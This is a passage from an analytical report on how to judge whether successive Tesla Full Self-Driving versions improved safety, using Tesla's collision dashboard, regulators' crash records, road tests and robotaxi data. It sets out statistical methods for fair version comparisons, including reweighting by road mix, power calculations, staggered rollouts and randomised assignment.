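| February 2026 | 830 | 4.40 billion | 5,300,676 | 2,175,763 |
| October 2026 | 1,579 | 9.48 billion | 6,006,200 | 2,031,221 |

Tesla doesn't give exact dates, but each edition covers the previous twelve months, so the November and February editions must share most of their miles. A new version therefore changes the average gradually. If a release halved the collision rate and supplied a quarter of the miles in the window, the published rate would fall by only 12.5 percent.

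The November 2025 edition covers mostly driving before v14 and the October 2026 edition mostly driving after it, with little if any overlap. Major collisions per mile fell by 15 percent between the two editions, with an interval of 7 to 22 percent. In the volunteers' logs, miles per critical disengagement rose 4.4-fold from v13.2 to v14. If miles per major collision had risen as much, the October figure would have been about 22 million instead of 6 million.

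Part of the difference comes from where people drove. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, calculates that city driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles between the two editions. At the dashboard's 2025 rates, that shift alone would make major collisions about 7 percent more common. If the mix of roads had stayed the same, the improvement would have been about 1.25-fold instead of 1.18-fold.

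Older cars also dilute the comparison. The totals are far larger than the mileage of HW4 cars in the dashboard, so they almost certainly include HW3 cars, which never received the full v14. Even so, a 1.25-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with one near 4.4-fold unless drivers greatly changed how closely they watch the road or other people cause a large share of the crashes.

The manual figure moved the opposite way, falling from 2.18 million miles per major collision in February to 2.03 million in October. People may have driven less carefully, but owners may also have used FSD for more of their easy miles and driven the difficult ones themselves. In that case, FSD's advantage over manual driving would have grown from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold partly because the manual miles became harder.

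An older Tesla series on miles driven per crash, which combined FSD with the simpler Autopilot, had no upward jump in the year of v12 and v13. The figure was 7.63 million miles in the first quarter of 2024 and 7.44 million a year later, according to InsideEVs. The second-quarter figure fell from 6.88 million (Teslarati, 2024) to 6.69 million. The third-quarter figure fell from nearly 7 million to 6.36 million, according to TeslaMagz (2025), which notes that the series usually peaks in the first quarter.

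A change in the mix of roads could explain why those figures fell while FSD's collision rate in the city also fell. For example, a system that averages 10 million miles per crash on highways and 2 million in cities would average 7.1 million overall if 10 percent of its miles were in cities. If its crash rate then improved by 10 percent on both kinds of road while the city share rose to 20 percent, the overall average would drop to 6.2 million. The older series also can't be joined to the new one, because Tesla bases its recent claim of "85% less crashes" on a revised method, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

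The twelve-month average will be slow to reflect v15, which customers began to receive on 21 November 2026. Every edition before late 2027 will include some driving on earlier versions.

### Koopman's objections

In November 2025, Tesla claimed that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions than the average US driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety. He objects first to the baseline, because the average US car is more than twelve years old and lacks safety equipment that every new Tesla has. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features reduces its apparent advantage on highways from 5.9-fold to 1.8-fold. Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct one, and says the benefit there is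 "clear and undeniable".

Koopman doesn't accept that comparison either. Owners who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than those who don't, and may live where the roads are better. FSD owners can also choose when to use it. The system reportedly switches itself off in sun glare, which leaves some of the most dangerous moments to the human driver.

Koopman's other objections concern missing crashes. A severe impact can destroy the equipment that reports it, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla leaves out crashes in which a car had to be towed but no airbag fired, while the US average includes them. Tesla's five-second rule covers much less time than the 30 seconds NHTSA uses, although drivers can need more than five seconds to understand an unexpected danger. Tesla also publishes no separate count of deaths. Koopman thinks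 a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

Many of these problems matter less when comparing versions. If lost data and the five-second rule leave out 20 percent of FSD collisions under both v12 and v13, both rates are too low by the same proportion, and their ratio is correct. The age of the average US car doesn't affect the ratio. A bias distorts the ratio only if it changes between versions. For instance, if drivers trusted a new version and left it on until the last second, more crashes would fall inside the five-second window, and the new version would look worse.

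The bias most likely to change between versions is in which miles the system drives. A release that handles glare, rain or heavy traffic better will drive miles that the previous version left to the driver. Its collision rate then reflects harder driving, so an improvement can look like no progress. A free trial can bias the result in either direction.

Tesla states much the same limits in the dashboard. Its comparisons separate four classes of road but don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and Tesla says readers should treat them as associations, not causal estimates. The company is less careful in its summary, where it takes the falling city rates as a sign that software updates are improving the system. The flat rate for manual driving makes that plausible for v13. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads before and after the update would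 test it properly, and Tesla has the records to do so.

### What regulators' records add

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems and driverless cars. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* explains that nobody can calculate a crash rate from these public reports alone, because they don't include mileage. The paper recommends that companies publish their mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and their three coauthors all work at Waymo, which already does this and so wouldn't have to change its practice.

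Crash counts can rise with mileage even if the driving hasn't become more dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, including four fatal ones, the most in any month. But the twelve-month total of miles driven with FSD had grown 2.6-fold in less than a year, so a record count would be likely even if the crash rate per mile stayed the same.

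Motorhead's post reports that crashes with airbag deployments rose by 160 percent on highways and 186 percent on other roads in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier, and argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. The road shares in the same post imply that FSD's twelve-month mileage rose 2.4-fold on highways and 3.0-fold elsewhere. Crashes per mile would then have risen by about 10 percent on highways and fallen by about 6 percent on other roads. Neither estimate is reliable, because the periods don't match exactly and the crash counts include Autopilot, but together they suggest that v14 did not dramatically change the rate of airbag crashes.

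Sorting the reports by software version would help more, but Tesla redacts much of what it files. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a filing on a fatal crash in Missouri in which everything is redacted except confirmation that driver assistance was engaged. Koopman says no other company redacts its reports as heavily. Outsiders can match a Tesla crash to a version only by the date of the crash, which is unreliable when several versions are in use at once.

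California's disengagement reports contain nothing on the change from FSD v11 to v12, because FSD is a driver-assistance system and the reports don't cover its customers' driving. The state has long required companies that hold permits for testing autonomous cars to report their miles and disengagements each year. These reports give the date and a short description of each disengagement but not the software version. Companies also choose where to test and use their own judgement about when to take over, so a sudden improvement from one year to the next may reflect a move to easier streets.

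### Driverless fleets

Driverless cars have no supervising driver, which removes the main reason that collision rates might not reflect better software. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research body IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars in four US cities had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. This average covers the whole study period, so it can't show whether Waymo reached that rate gradually or with one release.

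Researchers can in principle compare versions of a driverless system, as Scanlon's team note, but the area where the fleet drives keeps changing. They cite a study of one company's cars in San Francisco. The company first tested in areas where crashes were less common than the county average, then launched a commercial service in busier districts, where the expected crash rate was more than 30 percent above that average. A system whose driving never changed would have appeared to get at least 30 percent worse. Waymo publishes crash and mileage data for small areas of each city, so researchers could correct for this if they also knew when each version went into service.

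Tesla's robotaxis use a modified FSD and provide much less data. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Safety monitors rode in most of those cars. Through September, Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles with no one in the front seat, or one every 83,000 miles. A remote operator was driving in three of those crashes. The second rate is 0.69 times the first, but the interval runs from 0.35 to 1.33, so the cars may not have improved.

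Motorhead also sees a deterioration over the summer. The driverless cars had 3 crashes in each month from May to July, then 9 in August and 6 in September. The post gives only total mileage, not mileage by month, so it isn't possible to tell whether the crash rate rose. If the fleet drove two and a half times as far per month in August and September as in the previous three months, the rate didn't change.

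In its first robotaxi safety report, summarised in *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), Tesla claims 5 million km by 18 October 2026 with no injuries and no airbag deployments. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9 injuries and 4 airbag crashes over the same distance. By the rule of three, zero airbag crashes against 4 means a rate no higher than about three-quarters of the human one, and zero injuries against 9 would put the limit at a third. But Motorhead found a driverless crash in NHTSA's records for August or September in which someone needed hospital treatment. Tesla's count of zero injuries is wrong unless it defines injuries differently or attributes that crash to something other than its cars' driving.

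## Road tests, and how to compare two versions fairly

Anyone with a Tesla can test FSD without waiting for the company to publish data. A professional tester, unlike a volunteer, can choose the roads in advance and give every driver the same rule for taking over. The tests below show how often FSD needed help at a single point in time, but none gives comparable counts for two versions.

### AMCI's two tests

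AMCI Testing (2024), a firm that evaluates cars, drove a 2024 Model 3 with HW4 for more than 1,000 miles on v12.5.1 and v12.5.3, covering city streets, rural two-lane highways, mountain roads and freeways. Drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. If interventions follow a Poisson distribution, 75 in 1,000 miles is consistent with a true rate of one every 11 to 17 miles.

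AMCI Testing explained its rule a week later in *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024). Drivers had to take over whenever FSD put the occupants, other motorists or the public at risk. That is close to the volunteers' definition of a critical disengagement, but the results were very different. For v12.5.1, Electrek reports 174 miles per critical disengagement from more than 14,000 miles of volunteers' logs, and 31 miles per disengagement of any kind. Comparing AMCI's figure for one version with the volunteers' figure for the next could therefore show a thirteenfold jump even if both versions drove equally well. AMCI may have chosen harder roads than most owners drive. It also says that even professionals looking for mistakes had to concentrate to catch the worst ones, so owners may have missed some.

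AMCI reported the two versions together. If its drivers had covered 500 miles with each and counted separately, a difference of about 1.6-fold would have been unlikely to be due to chance. The one change AMCI does describe between the versions is in freeway exits. v12.5.1 began moving towards an exit only 0.2 miles before the ramp, and v12.5.3 waited until 0.1 miles, which leaves less than six seconds at 65 mph. Guy Mangiamele, AMCI Testing's director, took such regressions as a sign that FSD wasn't steadily solving its problems, but one behaviour can get worse while the overall rate improves. Both versions also still used Tesla's older code on highways, so this example doesn't show whether the end-to-end model got better or worse.

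Mangiamele also noticed that FSD could handle the same junction many times and then fail there. If it fails at a junction on one pass in ten, a tester who drives through once has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. The tester would need 29 passes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

In July 2026, AMCI Testing (2026) announced the results of another 1,000 miles of testing, this time with v14.3.4, and said that FSD had "dramatically improved". In the announcement, AMCI doesn't give the number of interventions or say whether its drivers repeated the 2024 routes. The drivers tested the car only in fair weather. They praised its control and lane positioning but found several navigation errors unacceptable. Cannon (2026) reports in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* that such errors forced drivers to take over.

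A count of interventions would have made it possible to estimate the improvement. If the drivers had intervened 10 times in 1,000 miles, compared with 75 in 2024, the improvement would have been 7.5-fold, with an interval of roughly 4 to 15. Separate counts for freeways would have been even more useful, because FSD used older code on freeways in 2024 and an end-to-end model in 2026. But even with those counts, the two tests couldn't have shown whether the gain came at one release, because they were 22 months and many releases apart.

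### Staged hazards in China

In July 2025, the Chinese car outlet Dongchedi closed a highway and staged dangerous situations for 36 cars with driver assistance, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). The figure of 216 crashes in Electrek's headline is probably the number of runs, since six situations times 36 cars is 216. According to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025), the state broadcaster CCTV took part, and Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six tests.

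Dongchedi then staged a city test with more danger to pedestrians and people on two wheels (Electrek, *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*). *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (Davidson, 2025) reports that the test used 26 cars and nine situations. Again, multiplying the two gives exactly the reported total, 234, so each car seems to have met each situation once.

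Passing five of six runs is consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 36 to 99.6 percent. Bridging News reports that, after criticism, Dongchedi said the results applied only to the specific situations tested, not to the systems' overall ability. Musk reposted the highway video and said Tesla had achieved the top results in China without local training data. The test ranked cars from different makers at a single point in time, so it provides no evidence about how fast any of them was improving.

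The method would suit a comparison of versions because the tester controls which hazards appear, but it would need many more runs. If the old version fails 20 percent of the time and the new one 10 percent, a tester needs about 200 runs with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With six hazards, each version would need about 33 runs per hazard. The tester would also have to keep the hazards secret, or a developer could train on them.

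### Tesla's fixed routes in Europe

Study 7 in Tesla's European dashboard has most of what is needed to compare versions. Between 1 June and 27 November 2025, trained drivers supervised FSD on one fixed route in each of six cities (Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome). They completed 611 runs of 28 to 57 km. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it never trained FSD on them.

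Each junction, crossing, traffic light or similar feature was a separate test. FSD passed if it got through without a takeover and failed if the driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. It passed 99 percent of more than 230,000 tests, but each run contained about 380 tests, so the 2,267 failures average 3.7 per run, or one every 6 miles. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, because one takeover at a junction with a light and a crossing could count as several failures. Tesla classes none of the failures as safety-critical. However, 846 of them were at traffic lights, and the volunteers' tracker counts a takeover to avoid running a red light as critical.

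The study doesn't compare versions or name any. v14 reached North American customers during those six months, so the drivers may have used several builds, and the average would hide any improvement or regression between them.

The results also depended on the route. In daytime, FSD failed 26 of 113 tests at highway exits in one city and none of 507 in the other five. If Tesla had tested an old version in all six cities and a new one in only those five, the score for exits would have become perfect even if the software hadn't changed.

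### How the mix of roads creates a jump

Owners choose their own roads, so the same problem affects their logs. Suppose a version has one event per 500 miles in the city and one per 4,000 on the highway. Drivers who cover 30 percent of their miles in the city will record

1 / (0.3/500 + 0.7/4,000) ≈ 1,290 miles per event.

Drivers who cover 70 percent of their miles in the city will record about 680. If this second group drove the old version and the first group drove the new one, the new version's figure would be 1.9 times the old one's, even if the software were identical.

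The mix also changes in practice. Tesla reports that on HW4 cars, the highway share of FSD miles fell from 73 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 62 percent in October 2025. With the rates above, that would cut miles per event from about 1,380 to 1,090, enough to hide a 27 percent improvement. The share had already dropped to 66 percent in October 2024, before v13, so v13 can explain at most about a third of the shift Tesla credits to it.

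Reweighting corrects for the mix of roads. The next example compares the same old version with a new one that is slightly better on both kinds of road.

| Version | City miles | City events | Highway miles | Highway events | Miles per event, as driven | Miles per event, half in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 140,000 | 280 | 60,000 | 15 | 678 | 889 |
| New | 60,000 | 100 | 140,000 | 28 | 1,563 | 1,071 |

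As driven, the new version looks 2.3 times as good. To correct this, a researcher calculates each version's event rate separately for city and highway, then combines the two rates in the same proportions for both versions. With half the miles in the city, the old version's rate is

0.5 × 280/140,000 + 0.5 × 15/60,000 = 0.001125 events per mile,

or one every 889 miles. The new version's figure is 1,071, so the real gain is only 1.2-fold.

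The choice of proportions matters when a release improves driving on one kind of road more than on the other, so the researcher should fix them before looking at the results. Two categories are also too coarse if one group's city miles are in quiet suburbs and the other's are downtown. Scanlon and colleagues describe a method for driverless cars that adjusts the expected crash rate for both where and when the cars drive. No method can reweight a category in which one version has no data, such as snow if nobody drove the old version in it.

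A fair comparison therefore requires more than dividing crashes by miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks crash rates above raw crash counts as evidence, but adds that comparing rates is valid only if the comparison also accounts for geography and operating conditions.

### How many miles a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan a test to have 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. If both versions drive the same number of miles and the new one is *r* times as good, the number of events needed on the old version is approximately

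7.85 × (1 + *r*) / (ln *r*)².

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold and the 80 percent power. If the new version halves the event rate, *r* is 2, and the formula gives 49 expected events on the old version and about 25 on the new one. The miles needed depend on how often the old version has an event.

| True improvement | Events on the old version | Miles per version, at one event per 13 miles | At one per 200 miles | At one per 2,000 miles |
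|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 520 | 6,800 | 104,000 | 1,040,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 119 | 1,600 | 24,000 | 239,000 |
| 2-fold | 49 | 640 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| 4-fold | 20 | 270 | 4,100 | 41,000 |

A test of fixed length becomes less informative as the software improves. AMCI's 1,000 miles were enough to detect a doubling at v12.5's rate. At one event every 2,000 miles, about what the volunteers record for v14, a test of that length would have no events 61 percent of the time.

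The 4,000 miles behind Electrek's early v14 figure were far too few to detect a doubling of v13.2's 444 miles per critical disengagement, which would have taken about 22,000 miles with each version. Tesla's European routes require much less driving, because FSD fails so often on them. At 3.7 failures per run, 13 runs would produce about 49 failures, roughly the number of critical disengagements expected from v13.2 in 22,000 miles. More runs would be needed in practice, because failures that repeat at the same spot are not independent, but even five times as many would be only about a tenth of the 611 that Tesla completed.

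These numbers are for detecting any improvement. Detecting a jump takes more miles, because the gain has to exceed what the trend predicts. If a release is four times as good as the old version and the trend predicted a doubling, the test has to distinguish a fourfold gain from a twofold one. That takes about 82 events on the old version instead of 20, or 163,000 miles per version if the old version has one event every 2,000 miles. Uncertainty about the trend increases the miles needed.

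Some owners will soon report driving long distances on v15 without a critical takeover. By the rule of three, 60,000 miles without an event would put the rate below about one per 20,000 miles. Since v14's rate is one per 2,000 miles, this would support a gain of at least tenfold, but not the 25-fold gain Tesla claims. Showing a gain of at least 25-fold would take 150,000 miles without an event, and a version that truly averaged 50,000 miles per event would go that far without one only 5 percent of the time. A longer test, in which some events are expected, is more realistic. Ten events in 500,000 miles would put the gain between 14-fold and 52-fold, if v14's rate were known exactly.

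### The same driver on the same roads

Driving both versions on the same roads removes the largest differences in the volunteers' logs. The tester first picks a route with a known mix of roads and sets written rules for when to take over, then drives the route many times with each version and compares the results place by place. Suppose each version makes several hundred junction passes, and 20 go wrong only with the old version and 8 only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

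Traffic, weather and season can still differ between the drives. A tester usually can't return to the old version after updating, so all the old drives come first, and if the update arrives in spring, the new version is tested in better weather. Two identical cars solve this if one stays on the old version. They can start minutes apart, and the drivers can swap cars halfway so that a nervous driver affects both versions equally. The drivers still know which version they have, and someone who expects the new one to be better may wait longer before braking. A second person could reduce this problem by judging recordings of each takeover without knowing the version.

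Informal comparisons often change more than the software. The reviewer in CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026) had driven FSD for more than six years in a 2019 Model 3, but he tried v14 in a new Model Y with different cameras and a newer computer. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, compared the same volunteers across versions, which removed differences between drivers but didn't account for differences in the roads they drove on each version.

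### Cars that update early and cars that wait

Tesla sends each release to some cars weeks before others, so a researcher can use the waiting cars to estimate what would have happened without the update. The researcher measures the event rate in both groups before and after the first group updates. Suppose the updated cars go from 5.0 to 3.0 events per 1,000 miles, which is 0.6 times the old rate, or a 1.67-fold improvement. Over the same weeks, the waiting cars go from 5.5 to 4.4, or 0.8 times the old rate, perhaps because the weather improved. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the update itself cut the rate by 25%, a 1.33-fold improvement.

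This removes the effects of weather, holidays and anything else that affects both groups equally. It also removes lasting differences between the groups, such as stricter drivers in one of them. It assumes that both rates would have changed by the same proportion without the update, which the researcher can check against earlier months. The early-access group may not meet this assumption, because its members are enthusiasts who may look for difficult junctions when a new version arrives, while people in the waiting group drive to work as usual. HW3 cars are also a poor comparison group for HW4 cars if Tesla sends the HW3 cars other updates in the meantime.

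### Assigning versions by lottery

Tesla could remove the differences between groups by sending a release first to a randomly chosen half of the cars with the same computer in the same region. After a month, it would compare everyone assigned the new version with everyone assigned the old one, including owners who never installed the update. Leaving those owners out would bias the comparison again, because people who put off updates may drive differently.

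The test could be small if it measured critical takeovers. Based on Tesla's mileage and customer numbers, a typical customer drives very roughly 460 miles a month with FSD. About 210 cars per version would cover 98,000 miles in a month, enough to detect a halving of v14's critical takeovers. Detecting a halving of major collisions in the same time would require about 640,000 cars per version, because they happen only once every 6 million miles. Tesla would not need to delay the release for more owners than it does now, since a lottery would only decide which owners wait.

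Even with random assignment, drivers may trust the new version more and so use it on harder roads or pay less attention, which can affect the collision rate per FSD mile. Tesla could instead count collisions over all miles, including the ones people drive themselves, since the two groups' total driving should be similar. But this makes an improvement in FSD harder to detect. If FSD drives half the miles and manual driving is as risky as the old version, halving FSD's collisions cuts the total by only a quarter. Detecting that takes about 220 collisions in the group with the old version, instead of 49.

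### Replaying recorded scenes

Replaying recorded scenes in a simulator removes differences in drivers, roads and weather, and is a safe way to test a version that isn't ready for the road. But as described earlier, the choice of scenes can favour one version, and simulated road users may react unrealistically.

A developer can correct for the choice of scenes by weighting each one by how common it is. Suppose a test has 1,000 hard scenes, which represent 1 percent of driving, and 1,000 ordinary ones, which represent the rest. The old version fails 100 hard scenes and 1 ordinary scene, while the new version fails 10 hard scenes and 1 ordinary scene. The total number of failures falls from 101 to 11, a 9.2-fold improvement. Weighted by how common the scenes are, the failure rate falls from 0.199 to 0.109 percent, a 1.8-fold improvement. The single failure in an ordinary scene accounts for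 most of the new version's weighted rate, so the developer should test many more ordinary scenes before trusting either rate.

Setting the weights and checking that the scenes include everything important both require data from real driving. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test mileage, concludes that developers will probably still need some road testing. The review found few detailed examples of how to put such methods into practice.

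### Picking the best of ten builds

A developer or an enthusiast can also create an apparent jump by choosing which builds to compare. Suppose ten builds all truly average 1,000 miles per event, and volunteers drive each for 10,000 miles. They will record about ten events per build on average, with some counts higher and others lower by chance. The luckiest build will typically have five or six events, or 1,700 to 2,000 miles per event. The unluckiest will have about 15, or 670 miles per event. Comparing those two would show a nearly threefold difference between equally good builds.

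The luckiest build's next 10,000 miles will probably produce about ten events again, so the build will seem to have become much worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can also make a fix look effective. If a developer releases a new build after an unusually bad month, the next month will usually be better even if the build changed nothing. The recovery in the volunteers' results in September 2025 may be an example.

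A researcher can avoid this error by using the first 5,000 miles of each build to choose the best one, then judging it only by the next 5,000. Roth chose the builds with the most data, regardless of their scores, which avoids most of the problem. Some selection bias may remain, because Tesla is more likely to leave a good build in use long enough to collect many miles.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

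Scanlon's team recommend publishing the plan for a safety study before the cars have driven many miles. In the plan, researchers should state their question, the data and outcomes they will use, and how they will adjust for differences in driving. They should also calculate when there will be enough miles for a clear result. More data can make selective reporting easier, because researchers have more ways to divide it and can wait until one of them produces a striking number.

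To support a claim about a jump, the plan should also specify the earlier build, the trend, and how large a gain would count as exceeding that trend, so that the developer can't pick a weak baseline afterwards.

The plan also has to define the period each measurement covers. Measuring each version separately gives the most direct comparison, but Scanlon's team warn that some versions never drive enough miles, and that it is unclear how large a change makes a new version. The alternative is to measure over equal distances, say every 100,000 miles, even if a period includes several builds. That gives a trend with similar precision at every point, but a period that includes both the old and the new version will blur any jump between them. A developer with enough miles could publish both kinds of measurement.

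In 2025, a group from universities, developers, research organisations and insurers published the RAVE checklist for reviewing the validity, openness and interpretation of such studies. Under its first items, reviewers check whether both sides of a comparison count the same kind of event, drive under similar conditions and use the same units. Mangiamele's comparison of FSD with automatic landing systems for airliners would fail the last check, because certification required those systems to fail less than once in 150,000 landings, while AMCI counted interventions per mile.

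The group wrote the checklist for crashes involving driverless cars, and an international standard based partly on it is at an early stage. A comparison of FSD versions would need a few more items, including the car's computer, the rule for taking over and any change in how the car monitors its driver. Scanlon's team also recommends that an independent party check the analysis. The Dutch vehicle authority could do this for Tesla, as it has already checked the company's collision counts against the cars' records.
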